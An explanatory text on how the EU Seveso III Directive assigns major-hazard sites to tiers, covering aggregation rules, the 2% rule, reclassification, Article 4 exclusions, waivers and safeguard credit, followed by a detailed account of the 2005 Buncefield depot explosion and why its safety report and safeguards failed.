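Goods that are only passing through a warehouse also count towards its total. The expert group discussed a warehouse with 20 tonnes of H1 substances, exactly the upper-tier quantity. Its operator described 16 tonnes as "transit storage", part of the transport chain that the Directive excludes. Counting only the other 4 tonnes would have put the warehouse outside the Directive. The group answered that the transport exclusion covers necessary stops outside establishments, not buildings designed for regular storage, where such substances are continuously present even if the individual drums change. The group did exclude fuel in the tanks of parked planes from an airport's total, because the planes are on the ground only for a limited time, but it counted kerosene in the airport's storage tanks and pipes.

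Waste counts too, and the operator has to classify it by its properties, like any other mixture. Contaminated soil counts when a site stores or processes it, but not while it is still in the ground.

#### Mixtures

A mixture counts at its full weight as long as it keeps the pure substance's hazard classification. Dilution can remove that classification, either by lowering the concentration below a limit in the CLP Regulation or by removing the hazardous property itself, for example when the mixture no longer ignites easily.

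Some entries set their own concentration limit. One covers 17 carcinogens, including hydrazine, and mixtures that contain more than 5% of them by weight. Its upper-tier quantity is 2 tonnes. The whole weight of the mixture counts, so 40 tonnes of a 6% hydrazine solution is twenty times that quantity, although it contains only 2.4 tonnes of hydrazine. If the operator adds 8 tonnes of water, the concentration falls to 5% and the entry no longer applies, even though the site holds just as much hydrazine. The solution may still come under another category. Quantities of the 17 carcinogens are also added together, so a site with 1.5 tonnes of one and 1 tonne of another is upper-tier.

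#### Heat, pressure and packaging

For flammable liquids, the quantity depends on how the operator keeps them. The Seveso Expert Group worked through a site with 5,000 tonnes of the solvent o-xylene at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes in use above its boiling point. The operator has to treat these as three different substances. Their upper-tier quantities are 50,000, 200 and 50 tonnes, so the sum is

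5,000/50,000 + 10/200 + 5/50 = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25

The site is lower-tier because its 5,000 tonnes just reach the lower-tier quantity. If the strictest figure applied to everything, the sum would be about 100. The group advises operators to assume the worst case where conditions fluctuate.

Explosives are close to an exception to the rule that protective measures don't affect the tier. Fireworks in division 1.4, the mildest class covered, have thresholds of 50 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 tonnes for the upper tier while they are in their approved packaging. When workers unpack or repack them, the thresholds fall to 10 and 50 tonnes, unless the operator can show that the hazard has stayed the same. A depot with 12 tonnes of such fireworks is therefore outside the Directive when the boxes are closed but can be lower-tier when they are open. The packaging matters because the original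 classification applies to the packed goods. Only the weight of the explosive inside the fireworks counts if the operator knows it; otherwise, the weight of the whole firework counts.

### The 2% rule

A stock's location within the site normally does not affect the tier. The one exception is that an operator may ignore a quantity of up to 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity if its location means that it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

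If the warehouse cuts its main ammonia stock to 84 tonnes but has another 3 tonnes in a refrigeration unit, counting all 87 tonnes gives a health sum of 0.32 + 0.435 + 0.25 = 1.005, which makes the site upper-tier. The 3 tonnes are less than 2% of ammonia's upper-tier quantity (4 tonnes), so the operator can leave them out if a leak or fire at the unit could not spread to anything else dangerous, for example because it stands alone in a far corner. The sum then falls to 0.99 and the site is lower-tier. The operator has to count the 3 tonnes if the unit stands against the wall of the chlorine store.

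The 84 tonnes elsewhere on the site do not prevent this. The Seveso Expert Group reads the rule as applying to the separate lot, not to the site's total stock of the substance. Neither its answer nor the Annex limits how many such lots an operator may leave out. This looks like a weakness, although each lot would have to pass the location test. The test concerns only accidents elsewhere on the site, so it makes no difference whether the far corner is next to a field or a school.

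The 2% limit is calculated from the qualifying quantity for the tier in question. For the lower tier, 2% of ammonia's qualifying quantity is 1 tonne, so the refrigeration unit counts wherever it is on the site. A substance with several hazards has to pass the test separately for each. Three tonnes of a substance in both H1 and E1 would count towards the upper-tier health sum, where the limit is 0.4 tonnes, but could be left out of the environmental sum, where the limit is 4 tonnes.

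The rule affects only the tier. If a site has to produce a safety report, the report should still mention small, isolated stocks and explain why they are not a major-accident hazard. The expert group accepts that these stocks may not need a detailed risk analysis.

### When a chemical changes category

Because Part 1 takes its categories from the CLP Regulation, a new finding about a chemical can change the tier of sites that store it.

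Suppose the distributor has cut its ammonia to 80 tonnes and the warehouse is lower-tier at 0.97. Toxicologists then find that one of the pesticides is more poisonous than they thought, and it moves from acute toxicity category 2 to category 1. The warehouse has just 1 tonne of it. That tonne now falls under H1, where the upper tier begins at 20 tonnes instead of 200, and the sum becomes

8/25 + 80/200 + 49/200 + 1/20 = 0.32 + 0.40 + 0.245 + 0.05 = 1.015

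The warehouse is upper-tier again, although its stock has not changed. Reclassification can also lower the tier. At 100 tonnes of ammonia, the site would become lower-tier if 15 tonnes of its pesticides lost their H2 classification, because the total would fall to 0.995.

This is consistent with a law based on hazard, because the pesticide was always that poisonous and the earlier tier was based on an underestimate of its toxicity. But the change can be large and hard for the operator to predict, since it depends on research into products that the company may only store for others.

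The EU has set a harmonised classification for many substances. For the rest, the manufacturer or importer classifies the substance and passes the result on, usually in a safety data sheet. The Seveso Expert Group gives phosphorus as an example. White phosphorus had a harmonised classification that put it in three categories of Annex I, as toxic, a fire hazard and dangerous to aquatic life. The other forms had no harmonised classification, so their status depended on the supplier's findings. Two suppliers who read the evidence differently could put the same stock in different categories, which could change the tier of the warehouse that buys it.

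#### The 2026 changes to the CLP Regulation

The EU's revision of the CLP Regulation does not appear to move any site between tiers directly. Negotiators reached a deal in June 2026. Ministers approved it in November, and publication is due before the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The changes described in *Chemicals*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, concern readable labels, digital labelling and advertising, and include no new qualifying quantities or tests for a hazard class.

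Suppliers will have 15 months to update their labels after an evaluation leads to a more severe classification. The Council of the EU's *Chemicals*, an overview of the legislation, presents the longer period as a way to reduce companies' costs. But a site's tier depends on the classification, not the label, so an operator who checks stock by reading the labels on drums could become upper-tier and not notice for more than a year. Asking suppliers for their current safety data sheets would be a better check.

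In 2024 the Council adopted a set of CLP rules, partly to identify hazardous substances faster. The deal also postpones these rules from January 2028 to January 2030. If the postponement covers the provisions for faster identification, some reclassifications and the resulting changes of tier will come later than planned.

### Staying below a line

An operator close to a threshold has good reason to stay below it. At a total of 1.00, the warehouse would need a safety report, formal emergency plans and, normally, yearly inspections. At 0.97 it avoids these, although the hazard to the town is practically the same.

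It is not possible to tell from the official figures how many operators adjust their stocks for this reason. The European Commission counts the sites the Directive covers, so a site that cuts its stock and drops out looks the same in the totals as one that has closed. The shares of the two tiers did not change between the 2015–2018 and 2019–2022 reporting periods, which makes a mass move from the upper tier to the lower one unlikely in those years. However, the shares would also have stayed the same if many operators had planned their sites from the beginning to stay just below the threshold.

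There is some evidence that companies try to lower the quantity that counts towards the tier without reducing their stock. One company argued to the authorities that its solvents should not count, because the Directive's definition mentions raw materials, products, by-products, residues and intermediates, and a solvent is none of these. The Seveso Expert Group rejected the argument because the list was meant to cover every chemical on a site. The claim about transit storage was similar, though that warehouse may only have been an illustration. These examples show that such arguments reach the authorities, but they are little help in judging how common the arguments are, and they don't cover operators who reduce their stock without asking anyone.

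An authority may also not know that a site is close to changing tier. Operators have to report a significant increase in stock in advance, and the expert group thinks 10% may be a reasonable measure of "significant" in many cases. If the distributor raised its ammonia from 80 tonnes to 85, an increase of about 6%, the total would go from 0.97 to 0.995, and the distributor might not have to report the increase. One more tonne would change the tier, and the distributor would have to report that beforehand.

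Whether staying below the threshold makes people safer depends on how the operator does it. The simplest way is to store less. If the distributor replaces its 100-tonne ammonia tank with an 80-tonne one, the worst possible leak becomes a fifth smaller, even if the alarms fail. A smaller tank does not necessarily mean more tanker deliveries. Their number depends on how much the distributor sells and the size of each load, so it rises only if the smaller tank forces the company to order smaller loads. The extra journeys would fall outside the Directive, and workers would have to connect and disconnect hoses more often.

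The distributor could also send the surplus 20 tonnes of ammonia to a depot in another town, which would lower the warehouse's sum to 0.97. If the depot held nothing else on the list, it would be outside the Directive, because ammonia's lower-tier quantity is 50 tonnes. The worst possible accident at the warehouse would be smaller, but the 20 tonnes would have moved from a site that must have a prevention policy and regular inspections to one that the Directive does not require to have either. The Directive also would not require anyone to tell the second town's residents about the new hazard.

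Splitting the site on paper does even less for safety. Suppose the distributor sells the chlorine business and its building to an independent company. There are now two operators and two establishments. The warehouse has a total of 0.75 and is lower-tier. The chlorine company has 8 tonnes, less than the lower-tier quantity of 10, so it is not covered. The drums are still in the same places, and a fire could still spread between the buildings, as it could between the covered plant and the uncovered warehouse next to it at Rouen in 2019. If the buyer were a subsidiary of the distributor, the outcome could depend on national law, because a state may treat whoever has decisive economic power over a plant as its operator.

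Replacing the substance can reduce the hazard itself. Many customers who buy chlorine to disinfect water can use bleach instead. Bleach is a solution of sodium hypochlorite, so it cannot escape as a cloud of liquefied gas, though it gives off chlorine if mixed with acid. The distributor would need 64 tonnes of 12.5% bleach to supply the same 8 tonnes of chlorine. Bleach this strong is corrosive and very toxic to aquatic life, but it is not in any section H category, so the health total would fall from 1.07 to 0.75. The environmental sum would stay the same, because the bleach would count as 64/200, or 0.32, as the chlorine did.

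## Excluding a substance or easing a duty: what counts and what does not

A company that cannot store less of a substance or switch to another may argue under Article 4 of the Directive that the substance could never cause a major accident. If the argument succeeds, the Directive stops applying to that substance throughout the Union. Showing that the company's own site is safe is not enough. Under other articles, a site's circumstances can ease some of its duties but cannot change its tier.

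### The test in Article 4

The European Union excludes a substance only if it is "impossible in practice" for it to cause a release of matter or energy that could create a major accident, in both normal and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. A very low probability is not enough. The words "in practice" mean that far-fetched scenarios do not count, but a warehouse fire is realistic, and Article 4 lists fire among the conditions that the evidence must cover.

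The case for exclusion must rest on one or more of these characteristics:

- the substance's physical form, in normal handling or after an unplanned escape;
- its inherent properties, especially those that determine how it would spread, such as molecular mass (a heavy gas tends to stay near the ground) and saturated vapour pressure (a measure of how readily a liquid evaporates);
- its maximum concentration, if it is part of a mixture.

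The Commission should also consider containment and generic packing "where appropriate", in particular where specific Union legislation covers them. Generic packing presumably means the packaging companies normally use for a substance, not a special container that one company has chosen.

### From notification to law

A Member State that thinks a substance passes the test notifies the Commission and sends its evidence. The evidence must include the substance's boiling point, reactivity and solubility, how it harms the body, whether it persists in the environment, and the temperatures and pressures at which sites store and use it. The Commission must then assess the substance. It can also start an assessment on its own initiative. Article 4 gives companies no right to apply, so a manufacturer has to persuade a government or the Commission to take up its case.

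If the assessment supports excluding the substance, the Commission presents a legislative proposal "if appropriate", and the European Parliament and the Council decide. Article 4 sets no deadline for these steps. Until the law changes, the substance still counts towards a site's tier.

The procedure seems to have had little effect so far. Article 29 requires the European Commission to take the implementation of Article 4 into account in its reports on the Directive. Yet neither its 2021 report, which covers 2015 to 2018, nor its 2025 report, which covers 2019 to 2022, mentions any substance that a state proposed for exclusion or that the Union excluded. A state may still have tried and failed, since the reports could easily have left out a rejected notification. They are much less likely to have left out a successful exclusion, because it would have changed the Directive's scope.

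### How to judge what is impossible

The Commission ordered a method for these assessments from the consultancy AMEC, which worked with INERIS, a French public institute for industrial risk, and the research body EU-VRi. The assessor looks at the substance's physical properties and how sites use it, identifies the worst-case scenario and models the consequences. AMEC's *Methods for assessing environmental consequences* (2014) is the part on environmental harm. One program for such modelling is the Joint Research Centre's *Accident Damage Analysis Module (ADAM)*, which calculates the physical effects and damage of an accidental release. The Centre designed it mainly to help national authorities apply the Directive.

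Another part of the method, AMEC's *Guidance on how to consider additional elements* (2014), covers containment, packing and the separation of stocks. It assumes that any substance that can escape from its container will do so, which rules out most arguments based on safety equipment. AMEC accepts that ventilation, leak collection and fire protection reduce the risk, but says they "cannot make it impossible".

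Containment still matters because it affects the worst case. Companies store liquid ammonia either at −33°C and ordinary pressure, in tanks that hold more than 5,000 tonnes, or at 20°C and about nine times that pressure, in tanks that hold less than 800 tonnes. An accident is possible with either type of tank, but ammonia from a broken cold tank would mostly form a pool and evaporate, whereas much of the ammonia from a pressurised tank would turn into a cloud at once.

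AMEC also rejected arguments based on keeping stocks apart. The 2% rule takes separation into account for small, isolated stocks at a particular site. But an exclusion under Article 4 applies to every site in the Union, and nobody could show that an accident involving all the tanks was impossible at every European plant that used the substance.

For packaging, AMEC looked at the European agreement on transporting dangerous goods by road, which relaxes some rules for small packages. Hydrochloric acid qualifies if it is in bottles of up to one litre, packed in boxes of up to 30 kilograms. AMEC did not think this reasoning could support an exclusion, because a warehouse, unlike a lorry, stays next to its neighbours. INERIS had also concluded in 2002 that dividing a load into small packages can limit the consequences of an accident but does not remove the risk. It found no simple relationship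 between how finely a load was divided and how serious an accident would be.

Some transport exemptions depend on concentration or form, which makes them more similar to Article 4. The road rules do not apply to hydrogen peroxide solutions below 8%, and the rail rules do not apply to sulphur in pellets or granules. AMEC thought it might be possible to draw parallels with such cases, but only after a review of the accident scenarios for each substance.

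Packaging can help an application if Union law makes it compulsory everywhere. AMEC suggests that the Union could then limit a substance's exclusion to when it is in that packaging or stored under certain conditions.

### Solid metal and scrubbed chlorine

Suppose a metal is very toxic to aquatic life, and a Member State asks the Commission to exclude it in massive form, meaning blocks and bars instead of powder. A block of metal does not evaporate or drift on the wind, and it stays in one piece if dropped. These properties follow from its physical form, so they are the same wherever the metal is stored, and Article 4 allows this kind of argument.

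The argument could still fail, because the state would have to show that no foreseeable fire could turn a dangerous amount of the metal into fumes or carry it into a river with the firefighting water. AMEC warns that a solid or coated substance can cause a major accident if it is exposed to fire. The state would also have to consider sites that melt or grind the metal. The Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) raised a similar point about the classification of lead. It thought that lead in massive form could well produce particles like those of the powder, because people can melt a lead brick at home to cast fishing weights, or grind it into smaller pieces. A state that relied on physical form would have to answer the same objection, although the committee was not assessing major accidents.

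Suppose a water company keeps 30 tonnes of chlorine in a closed building, where a scrubber would absorb any gas that leaked. Chlorine is a gas at ordinary temperatures and heavier than air, so its form and properties count against exclusion. The scrubber is equipment at one site, and even if Union law required one at every chlorine store, the pump could fail, the absorbing liquid could run out, or a hose could burst outside the building. A scrubber makes a release less likely to reach people, but Article 4 requires that a major accident be impossible, so the site stays upper-tier.

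The Union has often taken form and concentration into account without using Article 4. In Annex I, which appears in full in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2010)781* (2012), one entry covers certain nickel compounds only "in inhalable powder form", and another covers formaldehyde only at concentrations of 90% or more. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, with lower-tier quantities ranging from 10 to 5,000 tonnes depending on its composition and how it behaves in tests.

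Classification under the CLP Regulation can have the same effect. European Aluminium's *Tracing The Path* (2024), a guidance note from the industry's trade association, describes a compromise in which the Commission gave lead two entries, one for pieces of at least 1 millimetre and one for finer powder. If only the powder's classification matches a category in Annex I, a stock of ingots stays outside the Directive and nobody needs to apply for an exclusion. This may partly explain why there is so little record of Article 4 being used, because the easiest cases can be settled when officials classify a substance or legislators write its entry.

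### The 1996 rule on shorter safety reports

The 1996 directive allowed a more limited argument about individual sites. Under Article 9(6), states could shorten a site's safety report if the authority was satisfied that particular substances there were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard". The report then had to cover only the remaining hazards. For instance, the report for a site with blocks of a toxic metal and a tank of flammable solvent could have dealt mainly with the solvent.

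The metal would still have counted towards the tier, and the site would still have needed a report. The Commission had to set common criteria for these decisions. Each state had to send the Commission a list of the sites that benefited, with reasons, and the Commission passed the lists to a committee every year.

The 2012 directive has no equivalent, and its articles do not explain why. One possible reason is that Article 4 replaced the old rule and moved the decision from national authorities to the Union's legislators, so that a substance could no longer count as harmless in one country and dangerous in another. The old rule may also have saved operators little work. To show that a substance could not cause a major accident, they had to analyse what might happen to it in a fire or a spill, and a safety report consists largely of such analysis.

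The change left operators worse off if their substance is harmless only in the state in which their particular site keeps it. They can no longer use Article 9(6), and Article 4 does not cover their case.

### Who can change the quantities

The Commission cannot change the qualifying quantities on its own, because they are set in Annex I and Article 25 lets it adapt only Annexes II to VI to technical progress. Those annexes cover the contents of safety reports, management systems, emergency plans, public information and the criteria for reporting accidents. The changes must not substantially alter anyone's obligations, and either the Parliament or the Council can block them within two months. Raising chlorine's upper-tier quantity from 25 tonnes to 30, for example, would require the Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

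The Commission has more influence over which entry a substance falls under, because it adopts the updates to the CLP Regulation that set harmonised classifications. In France, Ineris' *Modifications introduites par l'ATP 21 du CLP* (2024) examines how the regulation's 21st update affects the scope of Seveso III. The grounds for such updates are scientific, however. When people commenting on the lead proposal raised socio-economic questions, ECHA's committee answered that these were outside its mandate.

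Article 29 required the Commission to assess, in its first report, whether the Directive's scope needed to change. In that report, published in 2021, the Commission said it would be able to make that assessment in 2023. The 2025 report does not contain it either.

### What the circumstances of a site can change

Article 12(8) lets the competent authority decide, based on the safety report, that an upper-tier site does not need an external emergency plan, one of the main requirements for that tier. The authority must give reasons. The site remains upper-tier, and the operator must still have a safety report and an internal emergency plan.

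At the end of 2018, 4% of upper-tier sites had such a waiver, about 200 out of 5,090. In both of the European Commission's reporting periods, authorities most often explained that the consequences of an accident would not extend beyond the site boundary or would not endanger people or the environment. For 2019 to 2022, the Commission also lists as reasons that nothing vulnerable was nearby, that a possible accident would have limited effects, and that dangerous substances were not always present. In the earlier period, some authorities said that other plans, such as those for marine emergencies or the local fire brigade, already covered the scenarios.

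Some of these reasons are stronger than others. If the worst credible fire would not reach the fence, a plan for the area outside would be of little use. An empty field next to the site is a weaker reason, because someone may build on it. The weakest is that the substance is not always there, since an accident on a day when it is present could be just as bad. Article 14(4) suggests that the legislators intended a stricter standard. When a site near a border has a waiver, the article describes the site as "incapable of creating a major-accident hazard beyond its boundary" and requires the state to inform the neighbouring state of the decision.

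An authority can also vary inspection intervals by site if it plans its visits using a systematic appraisal of hazards. The appraisal must cover a site's potential impact on people and the environment as well as its compliance record, so a well-run site with limited potential to cause harm may get fewer visits. The Commission says such a programme must be at least as effective as the usual fixed intervals. On average, 65% of upper-tier sites had a visit at least once a year from 2019 to 2022, and the rest came under such programmes.

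The safety management system must be proportionate to the site's hazards and the complexity of its organisation. A depot with eight employees that stores one fuel therefore does not need the committees and procedures of a refinery.

### The argument over credit for safeguards

None of this helps a company that wants its scrubber to count in setting its tier. It can reasonably ask why it must write the same kind of safety report as a careless competitor with the same stock.

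Wilson's objection to exempting low-risk sites applies here too, because the authority would have to verify the scrubber before it could assign a tier. It would then have to keep verifying it, since equipment wears out and trained staff leave. Authorities' resources are still limited. In 2022, 21% of external emergency plans had gone more than three years without a test. States mostly blamed the pandemic, but some mentioned a lack of staff or money. Also, if the scrubber took the site out of the upper tier, the operator would no longer have to produce the safety report that showed whether the scrubber was still reliable.

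It is much easier to measure how much chlorine is in a tank than to establish how often a scrubber will fail, though stocks still need checking because operators can misstate them too. Some safeguards, such as a thick wall or a long distance between two buildings, are also fairly easy to check. The Directive already gives a little credit for arrangements like these, through the 2% rule and the higher quantities for fireworks in their approved packaging. The case for wider credit would be strongest for safeguards that need no power, maintenance or operator.

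Active safeguards can fail when they are needed, and several can fail together. A power cut may stop both the scrubber and the leak alarm. Bad management, the main cause of accidents in the analysis behind the 1996 directive, can also disable good equipment. A safeguard can solve one problem and cause another. A relief system keeps a reactor from bursting, but at ICMESA the dioxin escaped through it.

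Accident figures give some support to using quantity to set a site's tier. Of the 442 major accidents between 2000 and 2018 counted in the Commission's 2021 report, 311 happened at upper-tier sites and 79 at lower-tier ones, and the tier is unknown for the other 52. Upper-tier sites had about four times as many accidents despite being fewer and having more safety duties. Part of the difference comes from the reporting rules, because the amount of substance involved is itself a reason to report an accident, and large sites meet that criterion more easily. The figures also do not separate well-run sites from badly run ones, so they cannot show whether a large site with excellent safeguards is more dangerous than a small site with poor ones.

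Credit for safeguards would also weaken the incentive to cut stock. If a scrubber halved the amount of chlorine that counted, a site could hold 48 tonnes, count it as 24 and stay in the lower tier. If the scrubber failed, the largest possible release would be twice as big as from a site that held only 24 tonnes. The present rule, however, does not reward companies with a lower tier for buying a scrubber, although Article 5 still obliges them to have one if it is a necessary measure.

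The remaining argument is about cost. In its 2025 report, the Commission states that "Safety is not a cost, but an investment" and reports that 35 accidents between 2019 and 2022 each caused at least €2 million of damage at the site. Those losses support spending on accident prevention, but they do not show that a company with good safeguards gains anything from writing a safety report about them. Neither of the Commission's reports gives the cost of preparing a safety report.

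Article 6 protects operators from some duplicated work by requiring authorities to accept equivalent information already submitted under other Union laws. A well-run site should also have much of the analysis already, because its managers needed it to choose and maintain the safeguards. Its extra cost is mainly for writing the analysis down, keeping it up to date and answering the authority's questions about it. These tasks cost money, but less than a site would pay if it had never done the analysis.

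## Buncefield: what a safety report must show and what one missed

An upper-tier operator records this analysis in its safety report. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London, and the vapour exploded, giving Britain reason to ask how useful such reports are. Britain was then in the European Union and applied the 1996 directive through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH). All three operators at the depot were in the upper tier, which the British rules call "top-tier", so each had to submit a safety report.

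### What the operator has to show

The purposes of the report have hardly changed since then. In Article 10 of the current Directive, the European Union requires the operator to:

- demonstrate that it has put a prevention policy and a safety management system into effect;
- demonstrate that it has identified the major-accident hazards and possible scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit their consequences;
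- demonstrate that it has designed, built, run and maintained everything linked to those hazards with adequate safety and reliability;
- demonstrate that it has an internal emergency plan, and supply the information for the external one;
- give the authority enough information to decide on new activities or buildings around the site.

Annex II lists the minimum contents of a safety report. The operator describes its management system, the site and its surroundings (including the weather, the geology and neighbouring sites that the Directive does not cover), the processes, and the maximum quantity of each dangerous substance. It then analyses the possible accidents and describes the equipment and people available to limit them. The operator may hire a contractor to do much of the work, but it must name the organisations that helped to write the report.

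For a petrol tank, the accident analysis might go like this:

1. The operator identifies the hazard. Petrol evaporates easily, and its vapour can burn or explode when it mixes with air.
2. It works out how petrol could escape: through a corroded floor, a broken pipe or an overfilled tank. Annex II requires it to consider operational causes, external ones such as a fire next door, and natural ones such as floods.
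3. It estimates how likely each scenario is, or describes the conditions in which it would happen.
4. It estimates how far the heat, blast or pollution would reach, and shows the affected areas on maps or in an equivalent description.
5. It shows that its measures are sufficient. They might include alarms, shut-off valves and bunds, which are walled enclosures that catch whatever leaks from a tank. It also reviews past accidents with the same substances and processes, and explains what it has done to prevent them.

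If the operator leaves out a scenario at the second step, it never estimates that scenario's likelihood or consequences, and the emergency planners do not hear of it.

States differ on whether the third step requires a calculation. Under Annex II, a safety report must give the scenarios and "their probability or the conditions under which they occur", so one authority can insist on a figure while another accepts a reasoned account of what would have to go wrong. Even where no figure is required, the operator's safety management system must include procedures for assessing likelihood.

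### An overflow in numbers

Suppose the level gauge on a tank fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An independent high-level switch should then stop the flow, but it fails 1 time in 100. An alarm should also prompt the operator on duty to stop the delivery by hand, and the operator misses it 1 time in 10. The tank overflows only if all three fail:

0.1 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0001 a year

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. If the switch is inoperative, it fails every time, and the result is

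0.1 × 1 × 1/10 = 0.01 a year

or one overflow in 100 years. For a depot with twenty such tanks, the difference is between one overflow in 500 years and one in five. The tanks look the same in both cases, and anyone who relied on the calculation in the safety report would still believe the lower figure.

Engineers call this method layers of protection analysis. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm takes its reading from the gauge, a stuck gauge also stops the alarm from sounding, so the operator has nothing to respond to and the factor of 1/10 becomes 1.

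| | Alarm independent of the gauge | Alarm dependent on the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fails 1 time in 100 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Switch inoperative | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |

The reliability of the switch also depends on how people look after it. A switch that is out of action 1% of the time is unavailable for less than four days a year. If a company takes twelve weeks to replace a broken switch and keeps filling the tank meanwhile, it uses up 23 years of that allowance.

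### What the authority does with the report

The competent authority must send the operator its conclusions on the report within "a reasonable period", which the Directive does not define. A new site has to wait for them, but an existing one can keep running in the meantime.

The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) describes how inspectors in Ireland examine a safety report. They apply separate criteria to the description of the site, its policy and management system, the predicted accidents, the technical measures and the emergency response. If the report meets the criteria, they accept it. Otherwise they either ask for more information or reject the report as seriously deficient and require a new one.

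Under Article 19, a state must prohibit the use of a site if the operator's measures are "seriously deficient", even if its safety report is well written. In deciding this, the state must take into account serious failures that inspectors have recorded. If the operator has not submitted its report on time, the state may prohibit use but does not have to.

Inspections cannot wait for the report to arrive, and one of the things inspectors must check is whether it adequately reflects conditions on site.

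The operator must review the safety report every five years, after a major accident at the site, and before a modification that could significantly affect the hazards. It must also review the report when the authority asks, if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. Such knowledge can come from accidents elsewhere and, as far as possible, from near misses.

### The night of the explosion

The three establishments at the Buncefield depot together had planning consent for 194,000 tonnes of fuel, nearly eight times today's upper-tier quantity for petroleum products. The explosion began at the one belonging to Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron that Total's staff ran from day to day. HSE and the Environment Agency, acting jointly as the COMAH Competent Authority, published the official account of what went wrong, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the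 criminal trials.

On the evening of Saturday 10 December, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but the screen in the control room showed a constant level. The gauge's three high-level alarms could not sound because the recorded level stayed below their trigger points. The independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a last alarm, did not respond either.

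At 5:37, petrol began to spill from vents in the tank roof. It broke into droplets as it fell, which helped it evaporate. There was no wind, and the vapour spread along the ground until the cloud was about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed the cloud and warned the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

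Over 250,000 litres had escaped by then. That is roughly 185 tonnes, well below the 2,500 tonnes at which the Directive now begins to apply to petroleum products.

The blast was far stronger than experts would have predicted. According to the initial report of the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, a standard method gave a pressure of 20 to 50 millibars in the car parks beside the depot, but the investigators' best estimate of the actual pressure was 700 to 1,000 millibars.

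The explosion and fire injured 43 people, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*. Nobody died, partly because the large industrial estate next door was fairly quiet early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Firefighters used 68 million litres of water, and much of it leaked out of the bunds with fuel and foam and polluted the groundwater. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at more than £1 billion.

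### Why the safeguards failed

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. That is about 50 times a year, or 500 times the rate in the calculation above. A stuck gauge causes an overflow only if a delivery continues long enough to fill the tank, so most of these faults did no harm. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found out why the gauge kept sticking. The supervisors did not record the faults in the site's defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

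The switch failed because it was missing a padlock. To test the alarm, a worker raised the switch's test lever, then returned it to horizontal, where the switch could detect a rising fuel level. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. The padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it in July 2004.

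The switch could therefore pass every test and still be useless afterwards, because the lever could fall as soon as the tester let go. A reader of a safety report could have learned, correctly, that the tank had an independent switch and that staff tested it periodically, without learning that it might not work. This supports the case against letting safeguards lower a site's tier.

Switch faults had also lasted for months. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use for about twelve weeks before its replacement switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank, Tank 911, had run without a working switch for at least nine months.

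The control room supervisors had little chance of catching the error. They had one screen for the gauges, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others that night. The screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. The supervisors controlled only one of the three incoming pipelines, and nobody told them when the flow into Tank 912 rose from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and had brought in an alarm clock partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full.

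### A worst case of one burning tank

The worst case the operators assessed was a fire in a single tank, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the emergency preparedness for, response to and recovery from incidents* (2007). HOSL's risk assessments did not cover a fire in several tanks at once, or the huge volume of fuel and firewater that such a fire could release. They covered the risk that bunds might overflow, but not the risk that heat might break them.

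The regulators had made a similar assumption. HSE based its advice to local planners on a large pool of burning fuel. The site operators and the authority had considered a vapour cloud at the gantry where tankers loaded, but judged that a pool fire would be more dangerous outside the site. They did not think an overflowing storage tank could produce such a cloud.

The severity of the explosion was harder to foresee than the vapour cloud. HSE's research summary, *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1*, accepts that no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion. But Lord Newton wrote in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* that the board had at first accepted the common view that the event was unprecedented, then soon learned of other large petrol vapour clouds elsewhere. A search of past accidents,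 which Annex II now requires, might have found some of them. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, a later study with American regulators, found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in little or no wind, so still air matters more than people had realised.

The operator has less of an excuse for leaving out a fire in several tanks. The COMAH Competent Authority found that HOSL knew before the accident that an explosion or a spreading fire could release large volumes of fuel and firewater. Participants in a 2018 exercise on the accident said that leaving out such fires was common practice because the industry considered them unrealistic.

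The clearest factual error in HOSL's safety report was about the bunds. HOSL said the site complied with industry codes, which required the joints in the concrete to be impermeable and fire-resistant. But the joints in three of its bunds had no waterstops (strips that keep liquid from passing through), and their sealant was not fire-resistant. Staff had already seen some joints leak. The difference in design mattered in the fire, as a bund elsewhere on the depot with metal waterstops did not leak significantly.

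The omissions also weakened the emergency response. The firewater pumphouse stood just downhill of Tank 912's bund, so the vapour reached the pumphouse early. The explosion destroyed the building and left the site without its own firefighting water. HOSL's current plans did not show some of the site's drains or a soakaway (a pit that lets water drain into the ground), although older company plans did. Two more soakaways lay in a dip in the lane outside, and investigators found them only after contaminated liquid had run through them towards the aquifer.

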